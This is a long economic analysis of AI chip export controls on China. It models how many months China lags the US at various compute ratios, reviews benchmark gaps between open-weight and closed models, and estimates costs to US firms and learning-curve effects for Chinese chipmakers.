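*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so g would be about 6 if the leader used the same amount of compute every year. But Epoch AI found that the compute in newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold a year. If the compute behind the best models grows at the same rate, g is about 6 × 2.5 = 15.

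For R = 4 and g = 6, the lag is 1.39 ÷ 1.79 = 0.77 years, or about nine months. At g = 15, it is 1.39 ÷ 2.71 = 0.51 years, or about six months.

| Leader's compute ÷ follower's (R) | Lag if g = 6 | Lag if g = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.8 months | 1.2 months |
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 6.1 |
| 7 | 13.0 | 8.6 |
| 21 | 20.4 | 13.5 |
| 49 | 26.1 | 17.2 |

Each halving of the follower's compute adds 4.6 months of delay at g = 6, or 3.1 months at g = 15, however much compute it had before. Faster progress shortens the lag in months even though the follower is just as far behind in compute.

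The delay a control causes is the lag with the control minus the lag without it. With IFP's 8-bit figures, banning all exports instead of allowing unrestricted H200 sales raises R from 4 to 21 in the case most favourable to the United States. This adds 7 months to the lag at g = 15, or 11 months at g = 6. The effect of actual policy looks far smaller. If China starts with 2.8 million H100e, ChinaTalk's figure, selling it the full 890,000 chips would shorten its lag by five to eight weeks. The sale of about 80,000 chips that Nvidia made in the quarter to October would shorten it by four to six days.

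These results depend on several assumptions:

- R stays constant, so both sides' compute grows at the same rate.
- g stays constant too.
- New algorithms reach the follower immediately and at no cost, and work as well on its smaller clusters.
- An H100e is equally useful to both sides, whatever the chip's software, memory or networking.
- Both sides give the same share of their compute to their best model.
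- Effective compute alone determines capability. The follower gains nothing by copying the leader's models.
- Both sides release their models equally soon after training them.

The assumption that algorithms spread freely is among the least realistic. When the evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic would have had little reason to make these cuts if its rivals already had the same methods.

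The formula can allow for secrecy. If algorithms improve a-fold a year and reach the follower d years late:

L = (ln R + d × ln a) ÷ ln g

With R = 4, a = 6, g = 15 and a three-month wait for new algorithms, the lag rises from about six months to eight. Keeping the algorithms secret would delay the follower even if it had as many chips as the leader, so attributing all eight months to export controls overstates their effect by two months.

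### How fast is effective compute growing?

The range of 6 to 15 for g may be too low. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports fourfold annual growth at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, both faster than the growth in the world's supply of new chips. If compute grew as fast as Anthropic's spending, g would be 24 and the lag for R = 4 would fall to about five months. But a developer whose compute grows faster than the world's is taking a larger share of the total, which probably raises R as well.

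Algorithms seem to matter more than chips. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. This is consistent with the estimates behind g = 15, in which sixfold growth from algorithms accounts for about two-thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale. Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

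That is not many chips by current standards. At 30 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, 20,000 H200s would complete 10^26 operations in about 14 weeks. ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received that many between them by August 2026. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) argued that the disclosure was bad news for any plan to limit AI by monitoring large clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models may not include the best ones. Anthropic's largest models could have used considerably more.

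There are also signs that progress sped up in 2026. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before developers refine the model for particular tasks. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. This does not mean that g is seven times higher, because loss and effective compute are on different scales, and the test text came from OpenAI's own code. If g had risen to 100, the lag for R = 4 would be under four months. But if the improvement came from methods that only OpenAI has, its rivals would fall further behind.

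### How far behind are Chinese models?

For a compute ratio between 5 and 7, the formula predicts that China trails by 7 to 13 months. Most measured lags are shorter. These measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but the comparison is still an imperfect proxy for the gap between China and the United States.

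Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on an index of many tests and finds when a public closed model first reached that score. Epoch AI does something similar with its own index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, does so for cybersecurity alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, separates tests with public questions from those with secret questions.

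| Comparison | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese), when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 (Raschka) | 64 days |
| The same model on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (American), 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Average on a general index since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 (Chinese) on cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months |
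| Cybersecurity, July 2026 (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| Public tests, older comparison | 4–6 months |
| Secret tests, older comparison | 8–10 months |

The two figures for Kimi, which the Chinese company Moonshot develops, differ because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The starting date is also debatable, because Moonshot sold access to Kimi from 23 October, only 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level on Raschka's index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that on that day a related index placed Kimi ahead of every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5. An analyst who wants a typical lag should average over many dates, as Epoch AI does.

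The longer lags on secret tests suggest that developers tune their models to the public ones, or that public questions leak into the training data. In either case, rankings based on well-known tests make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. The cybersecurity results are harder to explain this way because AISI writes its own tests. In December 2026 it found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June (AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). The lag was four or five months, depending on whether one counts up to Kimi's release or to the publication of its weights.

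A three-month lag would fit the formula if R were between 1.6 and 2, not 5 to 7. So either the formula is missing something important, or the national ratio is the wrong one to use.

### What shortens the measured gap

A follower can train its model on the answers of a leader's stronger model, a method known as distillation, and so gain some of the leader's capability without paying for the compute that produced it. Distillation can quickly bring a follower close to the leader but is less useful for overtaking it, because the follower needs a better model to learn from.

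American developers and security agencies say Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary that openly sides with the Chinese developers, offers Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample because it improved after American companies had tightened their defences against distillation. It adds that Moonshot attributed the previous version's gains to its own changes in model design. Neither point settles the matter, because Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences were tightened, and a company can both invent new designs and copy outputs. Nobody outside Moonshot could say how many months of compute, if any, it saved by copying.

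Rented compute is easier to put into the formula. It makes up more than a third of ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100e. If the American rule of November 2026 removed all of it and nothing else changed, the lag would grow by two to three months. If Chinese developers were still using rented chips, leaving those chips out of R would make the predicted lag two to three months too long.

Unreleased models have the opposite effect, making the true gap wider than the published one. Anthropic's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Raschka also warns that laboratories may have reached the scores earlier in private. Suppose the leader waits four months to release a new model and the follower waits one. A public lag of three months would then mean a real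 lag of six. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, so the adjustment depends on the difference between the two waiting times, which outsiders do not know.

The comparison with Amazon is another reason for caution. Amazon can buy all the American chips it can afford and also designs its own, yet its open model was about three months further behind than Kimi. Amazon may have had little reason to give away its best work, and a single model is weak evidence. Still, a company's skill and strategy can evidently change the lag as much as a large change in compute would.

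### Training, research and deployment

A country's total compute may be a poor guide to how capable its best model is, because developers use most of their chips for other things. At $4 an hour for each H200, the training run of 10^26 operations described above would cost about $190 million. Anthropic's total computing bill for July to September 2026 was close to $10 billion, according to Josh You. The rest of the bill covers answering users, experiments, and training runs that do not lead to a product. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* breaks down the company's compute by use. With the same breakdown for Chinese developers, an analyst could calculate a separate R for each use.

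A company that is short of chips can give its most important training run priority and use fewer chips elsewhere. It might limit how much each customer can use, charge more, or offer a smaller model. A chip shortage could therefore reduce the number of people using Chinese AI well before it held back the best Chinese model. IAPS estimates that 100,000 H200s would in theory let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reports. At that rate, the 80,000 chips that shorten the model lag by less than a week could serve about 640 million. These figures are for chatbot users, and a customer who runs AI agents all day needs far more compute.

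H100e are a poor measure of how much AI a country can deploy, as the H20 showed. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so the newest chips are better at running agents than their 8-bit speed suggests. A country that cannot buy them therefore loses ground in its capacity to serve users faster than the H100e count implies.

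Nvidia's marketing makes this disadvantage look bigger than it is. The company says its Blackwell systems are 30 times as good as the H200 at running models. IFP divides that by 2 because few developers fully use 4-bit arithmetic, by 3.5 because H200s could in principle work in larger networks, and by 2.5 because H200s are cheaper. That leaves an advantage of about 1.7 times for the same money. The network adjustment is doubtful because Nvidia no longer appears to sell H200s set up that way. Industry experts told IFP that, without those larger networks, Blackwells are typically 2.5 to 5 times as cost-effective for large models that must respond quickly. For many simpler jobs, the two chips are about equal.

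Research is the hardest of the three to observe. A laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and will probably find fewer improvements of its own. This hardly matters if it can copy other laboratories' improvements, but if the leaders keep their methods secret, the follower's algorithms improve more slowly, and the lag grows each year instead of settling at the level the formula predicts. A shortage of chips for deployment could have a similar effect. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may pull ahead in one area by training directly on user feedback, and a company that cannot serve many users gets less of it.

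### Two readings of a narrow gap

Some people conclude from a gap of three or four months that the controls have failed. If the aim is to deny China the capability, this is hard to dispute, since Chinese developers have it soon after American ones do. Others reply that the gap would have been even narrower if China could have bought chips freely. Suppose free sales would have lowered R from 5 to 2. The formula implies that the lag would then have been four to six months shorter. That is more than the whole gap on the general indexes, so the formula, taken literally, would put China ahead now. If Chinese developers depend on copying American models, they would more likely have caught up and stayed level, and the controls would have delayed them by about three months.

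A shrinking lag is also weak evidence that controls are becoming less effective. AISI's estimate of the cybersecurity lag fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. China may have obtained more compute or used it better, but the lag would also have fallen if effective compute had started growing faster everywhere. Gaps in test scores help distinguish these explanations. On Epoch AI's general index, the average gap between open and closed models went from about 7 points in an earlier estimate to about 8 in 2026, so open models were not catching up by that measure.

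The rule on rented compute offers a better test than the current size of the gap, because it cuts off a large source of compute at a known date. If the rule works and compute matters as much as the formula assumes, the gap should widen by two to three months as Chinese developers finish models already under way and start new ones with fewer chips. But Nvidia's halt in H200 sales and the American campaign against distillation came within weeks of the rule, so a wider gap in 2027 could be due to any of them.

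## Estimating the cost to the exporting country's firms

An analyst who concludes that a control causes a few months of delay also has to estimate what it costs the companies that lose sales. Adding up the lost sales usually exaggerates this cost, as it did in the estimate for the Cold War controls. Economists therefore study share prices, which reflect the profits investors expect, or compare affected companies with similar unaffected ones. Where no past case is similar enough, they simulate the loss.

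### Event studies

An event study estimates how much of a change in a share's price is due to one piece of news. The analyst uses an earlier period to work out how the share normally moves with the market, then uses that relationship to calculate the expected return on the day of the news. The "abnormal return" is the actual return minus the expected one, and the analyst adds up the abnormal returns over several days.

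Suppose a chipmaker's shares usually move 1.5 per cent when the market moves 1 per cent, and the government puts the chipmaker's main Chinese customer on the Entity List on day 0.

| Day | Market | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0% | −1.5% | −3.5% | −2.0% |
| 1 | +0.4% | +0.6% | −0.2% | −0.8% |
| 2 | +0.2% | +0.3% | +0.6% | +0.3% |
| Total | −0.4% | −0.6% | −3.1% | −2.5% |

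If the chipmaker was worth $40 billion, the listing cost its shareholders about 2.5 per cent of that, or $1 billion.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to American companies whose Chinese customers the Commerce Department put on its control lists between 2010 and 2022. It covers 250 cases involving 156 suppliers, mostly makers of electronics and industrial machinery. In the 20 days after each announcement, the suppliers' shares did 2.5 per cent worse than expected on average. This shortfall came to $857 million in market value for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all of them.

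The average fall of 2.5 per cent is more reliable than the $130 billion total. Given how much the 250 returns varied, the true average was probably between 1.2 and 3.8 per cent. The total appears to be 2.5 per cent of the suppliers' combined market value. That implies an average market value of $34 billion, but the median supplier had assets of only $1.9 billion, so a few very large suppliers must account for most of the total. If their shares fell by less than 2.5 per cent, $130 billion is too high. It could also be too low, because it counts only one loss per supplier and some suppliers went through several listings.

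A fall in market value covers all future years, so it is not directly comparable with one year's lost sales. If investors require a return of 8 per cent, $130 billion is equivalent to about $10 billion a year for ever. The fall measures shareholders' losses, but not employees' losses, rival suppliers' gains or the control's effect on security. It also depends on what investors already expected. If they had thought a listing 60 per cent likely, the announcement would lower the price by only 40 per cent of the full loss.

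A firm's share price can also fall for reasons other than the lost customer. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* (Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, 2025), a follow-up with a slightly different sample, found an average fall of 3.6 per cent. It also found that exposed fund managers quickly sold the affected shares. They sold shares in other companies that export to China too, apparently because they feared more controls. Part of the fall may therefore reflect controls that the government had not yet imposed.

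An event study would reveal very little about the effect of Nvidia's halt in H200 sales, because nobody could reliably separate it from the effects of other news on that day's share price. Nvidia disclosed the halt together with its quarterly results, one day after the new rule on rented compute. The results were also its first since Jensen Huang had stepped down as chief executive, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

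### Comparing suppliers over time

Difference-in-differences uses company accounts instead of share prices. Suppose the revenue of affected suppliers grows by 3 per cent after a control, and that of similar unaffected suppliers by 12 per cent. The estimated effect is −9 percentage points, even though revenue grew in both groups. The method assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the control.

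Crosignani and colleagues compared 126 affected suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industries that also exported to China but had no listed customer, or none yet. They used company accounts from 2007 to 2022, and the comparison covers the three years before and after each listing. To study lending, they used confidential bank data on a smaller group of companies, 71 of which were affected.

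| Outcome | Estimated effect on affected suppliers |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Operating profit | −25% of its average level |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Number of customers | About −13% |
| Term loans from banks | About −47%, but anything from −13% to −67% is plausible |

The last two effects are calculated from the study's coefficients. Banks also charged affected suppliers higher interest and lent to them for shorter periods, but did not significantly reduce their credit lines.

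The suppliers stopped selling to listed customers, as regulators intended, but they also ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50 to 75 per cent more often. They may have worried that these customers would resell goods to listed firms or be listed next. The suppliers formed fewer new relationships in China as well. The study reports a decline of 60 to 68 per cent, but its coefficients, −0.47 and −0.52, imply only 38 to 41 per cent (for example, 1 − e^−0.52 = 0.41). The larger figures seem to come from dropping the minus sign.

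Over the next three years, the suppliers did not make up for these losses with new customers in the United States or in allied countries. They may have sold more to their existing American customers, which the data would not show because they record who trades with whom but not how much. The fall in revenue suggests that any such increase did not fully replace the lost sales.

Profits fell by a quarter and share prices by only 2.5 per cent, which would make sense if investors expected the damage to be temporary. If a company worth 25 times its annual profit loses a quarter of that profit for three years, it loses three-quarters of one year's profit, or 3 per cent of its value (0.75 ÷ 25). A permanent loss of a quarter of its profit would reduce its value by about 25 per cent.

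The comparison could exaggerate the cost for three reasons. Where the government had listed a customer more than once, the researchers kept the case only if the first listing caused the largest fall in the supplier's share price. This removed 17 of 156 cases, and they say that including them gives similar but noisier results. Affected suppliers also had more of their customers in China (9.4 per cent, against 5.8 per cent for unaffected firms), so other trade disputes in those years may have hurt them more. And if an unaffected American rival takes over a $10 million order from an affected supplier, the gap between the groups widens by $20 million although the country has lost nothing.

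In *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Basker and Kamal (2026) found similar side effects from the 2014 American restrictions on exports to Russia. Affected companies also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. Neither study provides much evidence about the chip rules themselves, because the first covers a period ending in 2022, the year of the first broad chip rule, and the second concerns a much smaller market.

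### The ITIF simulation

Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, a report for the think tank ITIF, simulates a far more drastic policy in which American companies lose all their chip sales to China at once. The calculation uses figures for 2024:

lost sales = $630.5 billion of world chip sales × 24 per cent bought by China × 50.7 per cent supplied by American firms = $76.7 billion

lost research spending = $76.7 billion × 17.7 per cent = $13.6 billion

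The 17.7 per cent is the share of revenue that American chip companies spent on research and development in 2024, so research spending falls by the same proportion as revenue, about 24 per cent. Employment also falls by that proportion, a loss of more than 80,000 jobs in the industry. In a milder scenario, American firms lose a tenth of their Chinese sales because of listings, which reduces their revenue by $7.7 billion.

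The $77 billion is the size of the market, not a prediction of how companies would respond to losing it. In the model, American companies sell none of the chips elsewhere. ITIF (2019) forecast that broad controls on emerging technologies would cost $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion in exports over five years. The newer figure covers only one year but is larger, mainly because its scenario is extreme.

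The simulation covers every kind of chip, including memory and sensors, so it does not estimate the cost of controlling AI chips specifically. Its baseline is also badly out of date. It projects that all American chip companies together would earn $396 billion in the fifth year if they kept the Chinese market. By October 2026, Nvidia alone was earning at a rate of $463 billion a year, although some of this came from networking equipment and complete systems.

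### Does lost revenue reduce research?

Long assumes that companies cut research spending by 17.7 cents for every dollar of sales they lose. Nvidia's accounts, published in November 2026, can be used to roughly test this assumption because the company's revenue had doubled in a year.

| | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $57.0 billion | $115.8 billion | +103% |
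| Operating expenses | $5.8 billion | $9.2 billion | +57% |
| Operating expenses as a share of revenue | 10.2% | 7.9% | |

Nvidia's operating expenses, which include selling and administration as well as research, rose by $3.4 billion while its revenue rose by $58.8 billion. Unless Nvidia cut its other operating expenses, at most 6 cents of each extra dollar of revenue went to research.

Nvidia also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders during the quarter, three times its operating expenses. It could have covered the loss of its $2.4 billion of licensed Chinese sales by buying back fewer shares. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, reports that Nvidia expected operating expenses to rise to about $11 billion in the following quarter, even though it assumed no sales of data-centre chips to China in that quarter.

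The industry's longer record fits ITIF's model better, with research averaging 18.3 per cent of revenue from 2015 to 2024, close to the model's 17.7 per cent. But strong demand for chips raises both revenue and research, so the steady ratio does not prove that losing a market would reduce research in proportion to revenue.

The New York Fed study did not measure research, which is a chip designer's main investment. *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), a summary by the same researchers, interprets the steady capital spending as a sign that controls hurt short-term profits more than long-term investment. That may be right for companies with factories, but capital spending is a poor measure of a chip designer's investment.

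Smaller companies are more likely to cut research when sales fall, especially if banks are reluctant to lend to them. Even a rich company may drop a project if export controls leave it with fewer customers. Suppose a new design costs $1 billion to develop and should bring in $1.2 billion of profit before that cost. If a fifth of the profit would have come from China, losing those sales leaves $960 million, and the design is no longer worth developing. A design that should bring in $5 billion would still be worthwhile after the same proportional loss. The effect on research therefore depends on how many projects were only just worth doing, which neither the ITIF model nor Nvidia's accounts can show.

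### When another customer is waiting

Both the past evidence and the simulation may be misleading for AI chips in 2026, when customers want more chips than the industry can make. In August Nvidia forecast 70 per cent revenue growth for its next fiscal year while warning of memory shortages, according to Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B*. If Nvidia can sell the same chip to someone else, a ban costs it only the difference in price:

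loss per chip = price the Chinese customer would pay − price the next customer pays

The table applies this to Nvidia's licensed sales of 80,000 H200s to China in the quarter to October, at the assumed price of $30,000 each. The second row uses Nvidia's overall gross margin of about 75 per cent.

| What happens without the Chinese sale | Nvidia's loss |
|---|---|
| The chips already exist and nobody else wants them | $2.4 billion |
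| Nvidia does not make the chips and the capacity stands idle | $1.8 billion |
| Another customer pays $27,000 per chip | $0.24 billion |
| Another customer pays $30,000 per chip | Nothing |

If Nvidia had to absorb the 25 per cent charge on licensed exports, it would keep only $22,500 from a $30,000 sale to China, so it could even gain by selling to another customer for $27,000 instead.

The H20, which Nvidia had designed for China, was closer to the first row. When the licence requirement took effect in 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for supplies it had promised to buy. The charge was less than the $5.5 billion it had first expected because it reused some materials. It later sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, so the chips still had some value elsewhere.

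Adding the write-down on unsold chips to the full value of the lost sales counts the production cost twice. If a chip cost $5,000 to make and would have sold for $12,000, the company loses $12,000, which is the $5,000 it writes off plus $7,000 of profit. Adding the write-down to the lost sale would overstate the loss as $17,000.

By November 2026 losing the Chinese market seemed to matter much less. Licensed sales to China had been 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that the company left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast, which was still higher, at about $130 billion. The forecast covers an extra week, so although total revenue would rise by about 12 per cent, revenue per week would rise by only about 4 per cent. But Nvidia had increased its commitments to buy supplies from $279 billion to $390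 billion, according to secwatch.observer, so it evidently expected other customers to take the chips.

These results show that Nvidia could do without the H200 licences, but export controls as a whole could still cost it revenue. Without the controls, Chinese companies would also bid for its newest chips and, if supply could not grow, push up prices for all buyers. A 2 per cent price increase would have added about $2.2 billion to Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter, nearly as much as the licensed sales. Much of that money would have come from American cloud companies, so part of what the controls cost Nvidia is a gain for its American customers.

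### Losses that come later

Opponents of controls reply that the real damage comes after the shortage ends. ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023) argues that chip companies need a large world market because they pay most of their costs before they sell the first chip. Suppose a design costs $5 billion and each chip costs another $5,000 to make. The average cost per chip is $10,000 if the company sells a million, but $11,250 if it sells 800,000. The average cost rises only if the company sells fewer chips in total, which doesn't happen while other customers buy everything it can make.

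Software could make the loss last longer. A Chinese developer that has rewritten its programs for Huawei's chips may not want to rewrite them again when Nvidia's chips become available, and its work may help make Huawei's platform a standard in other countries.

Suppose an American export control stops Nvidia from selling to a Chinese customer that would have given it $750 million of profit a year. For two years Nvidia loses nothing, because it sells the chips to others at the same price. Supply then catches up with demand, so Nvidia can no longer replace the lost sales, and the customer stays with Huawei for another five years. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, the lost profit is worth about $2.35 billion today, and none of it would appear in Nvidia's accounts for the first two years. If there was a 60 per cent chance that Beijing would have pushed the customer towards Huawei anyway, the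 control accounts for only about $0.9 billion of the loss.

An event study should in principle capture such losses, since share prices reflect expected profits many years ahead. But investors would have to guess how long customers will stay away, and they have little experience to go on.

CEPA, a think tank, argues that tighter American controls on machine tools in the 1980s drove American toolmakers out of business and left the country dependent on foreign suppliers. But Japanese toolmakers were also winning customers with cheaper computer-controlled machines, and the dollar was very strong in the middle of the decade. To separate the effect of the controls from these other causes, a researcher would have to compare American makers of controlled tools with American makers of uncontrolled ones.

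In a debate with Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study, CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* accepts that controls reduce American companies' sales but argues that what matters is their position relative to foreign competitors. On this view, the greater danger is that other countries' companies supply China instead, helping it develop its own products and then displace American ones around the world. Critics of the controls fear the same outcome but think withholding American chips will bring it about sooner.

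## Estimating how the restricted country's industry responds

Whether withholding American chips helps a Chinese competitor emerge sooner depends on what Chinese producers do with the customers they gain. When Washington stops Nvidia from selling a chip in China, buyers who would have chosen Nvidia have to consider Huawei. This helps Huawei much as a Chinese import ban would. Huawei gets more orders, and making more chips lowers the cost of each one.

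An ordinary import ban would leave Huawei free to buy foreign machines and parts. American controls cover chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory as well as AI chips, so they bring Huawei customers but make it harder for the company to supply them. The analyst should estimate these two effects separately, because a government could keep the controls on chips and drop those on tools and memory, or do the reverse.

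### The learning curve

Costs fall with experience because engineers find the causes of defects, workers make fewer mistakes and machines stand idle less often. Economists usually measure experience by cumulative output, the total a producer has ever made:

cost now = starting cost × (cumulative output now ÷ starting cumulative output)^(−b)

If costs fall by 20 per cent each time cumulative output doubles, then 2^(−b) = 0.8, which makes b about 0.32.

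Suppose a Chinese company has made 200,000 AI chips, and the latest cost $20,000 each. It sells 100,000 chips a year if Chinese customers can buy American chips freely, and 400,000 a year under an export control.

| Years from now | Cost per chip with free imports | Cost per chip under the control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17,600 | $14,000 |
| 2 | $16,000 | $11,900 |
| 3 | $14,900 | $10,700 |
| 5 | $13,400 | $9,200 |

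After three years, the control has lowered the company's cost by $4,200, or 28 per cent. The reduction hardly grows after the second year, because each doubling of cumulative output takes more chips than the last. To halve its starting cost, the company has to raise its cumulative output to 8.6 times the starting level.

### Lasting industry or costly substitute

According to the infant-industry argument, temporary protection can make an industry competitive. Economists traditionally apply two tests, named after John Stuart Mill and Charles Bastable. Protection passes Mill's test if the industry can eventually survive without it, and Bastable's if the later gains make up for what buyers lose in the meantime by paying more for worse products.

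To pass Mill's test, the protected company must learn a lot from its own production and be able to expand. Its costs must also fall below those of foreign rivals, which are improving too. Suppose an American company can supply the same computing power for $12,000. If that price stayed the same, the Chinese company in the example would match it after two years. If the American price fell by 15 per cent a year, it would be about $7,400 after three years and $5,300 after five, and the Chinese company would be further behind than when it started to catch up. Its customers would switch back to American chips as soon as they could.

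Even an expensive substitute can weaken an export control, because it reduces the supplying country's leverage. A government that wants chips for its armed forces may be willing to pay double for them. Bastable's test is therefore a better guide to whether protection makes the restricted country richer than to whether its government will keep paying for it.

### French cotton under Napoleon

Governments usually choose which industries to protect, and they may choose ones that would have succeeded anyway. Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, avoided this problem by studying protection that was largely an accident of war. Britain had mechanised cotton spinning in the late eighteenth century, and French spinners could not compete. Fighting began to disrupt trade in 1803, and in late 1806 Napoleon banned British goods from the Continent.

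The blockade worked much better in the north than in the south. The British navy dominated the Mediterranean, and after Spain revolted against French rule in 1808, smugglers could bring British yarn across the Pyrenees. Yarn for northern France had to take long detours, so spinners there gained far more protection than those in the south.

Juhász used shipping reports to find the cheapest route from London to each French department, counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land. During the blockade, the average distance rose from the equivalent of 379 kilometres by land to 1,055. Juhász then compared the growth in spindles between 1803 and 1812 in departments with larger and smaller increases in distance. A department at the 75th percentile of the increase gained more spinning capacity than one at the 25th, and the difference was about as large as the average department's capacity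 at the end of the blockade.

The advantage lasted, with one extra spindle in 1812 leading to about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. French cotton exports also grew substantially, in absolute terms and relative to Britain's. This export growth is evidence against the economist Eli Heckscher's view that the wartime growth was a "hothouse" effect. The industry's survival alone would not refute him, since France kept tariffs on cotton goods after the war. In the published version, Juhász (2018) found that the better-protected regions had higher industrial output per person only until the second half of the century.

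Comparing regions can overstate the national gain. Spinning declined in the more southern regions in the long run, so some of the northern growth may have come at their expense.

Britain also banned exports of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843, which makes the parallel with chips closer. French manufacturers got round these bans by obtaining blueprints and hiring British engineers. But their task was easier than SMIC's, because an early spinning machine cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, while a chip factory costs billions of dollars and needs tools that very few companies can make.

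Smith (2018) reports in *Testing the infant-industry argument* that Juhász cautions against using the result to justify protection today, because multinational companies can now move technology and people between countries much more easily. Chip controls obstruct those movements, so this objection is weaker for China. Juhász also says infant-industry arguments work only for countries behind the technological frontier, a condition China meets in chipmaking.

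### Learning from other countries' factories

A chipmaker also learns from production elsewhere, through its toolmakers, its customers and the engineers it hires. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimate how much, using confidential industry data for 2004 to 2019. In simplified form, they define a producer's experience with a chip technology as:

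experience = its own past output of that technology + α × its past output of other technologies + μ × other countries' past output of that technology

The parameter α measures how much knowledge carries over between technologies, and μ measures how much crosses borders. Goldberg and colleagues estimate a learning rate of about 22 per cent, with strong spillovers between countries. When they ignore those spillovers, learning appears much weaker.

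Cross-border learning can reverse the effect of a control. Suppose that, in the example of the Chinese company, foreign factories have made 8 million similar chips and will make 4 million more each year. With free trade, the company keeps learning from foreign production, but under the control it learns nothing from new foreign output, though it keeps what it has already learned.

| Value of foreign experience (μ) | Experience after three years of free trade | Experience after three years under the control | Effect of the control on cost |
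|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 million | 1.4 million | 28% lower |
| 0.05 | 1.5 million | 1.8 million | 6% lower |
| 0.1 | 2.5 million | 2.2 million | 4% higher |

If the company learns a tenth as much from a foreign chip as from one of its own, the control slows its progress despite quadrupling its sales. A ban on finished chips would help Chinese producers much more if it left their contact with foreign toolmakers and engineers intact.

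Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They think China has struggled to reach the frontier with policies similar to those of Korea and Taiwan because it had less access to American technology. Their data don't identify how knowledge moved between countries, so an analyst can't use them to determine how much of μ a particular control would remove. The estimates also end before the first broad chip rule.

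### What companies tell investors

*Geoeconomic Pressure* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence, using a language model to analyse earnings calls and analyst reports. The model first identifies documents that discuss export controls, tariffs, sanctions or similar policies, then answers about 55 more detailed questions on each of them.

One question is whether the company is increasing its research because of export controls. The model should answer yes only if the company itself gives the controls as the reason. Rigol, a Chinese maker of electronic measuring instruments, counts as a yes because it told investors in 2023 that foreign controls had made more research and investment necessary. Clayton and colleagues score an increase as 1 and a cut as −1, then average the scores.

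Companies affected by tariffs mostly reported changing their prices. Those affected by export controls were more likely to report extra research and investment, and almost all of the increase was in the countries the controls targeted.

The 2026 version of *Geoeconomic Pressure* covers 1.2 million documents. Its regression implies that Chinese companies discussing controls on China were about 33 percentage points more likely to report increasing research than Chinese companies discussing other controls. A later regression in Pflueger's *Discussion* (2026), with more than twice as many observations, gives 37 points. The estimate for targeted companies in other countries rose much more, from 3 points to 18, so the response may be less specific to China than the earlier version suggested.

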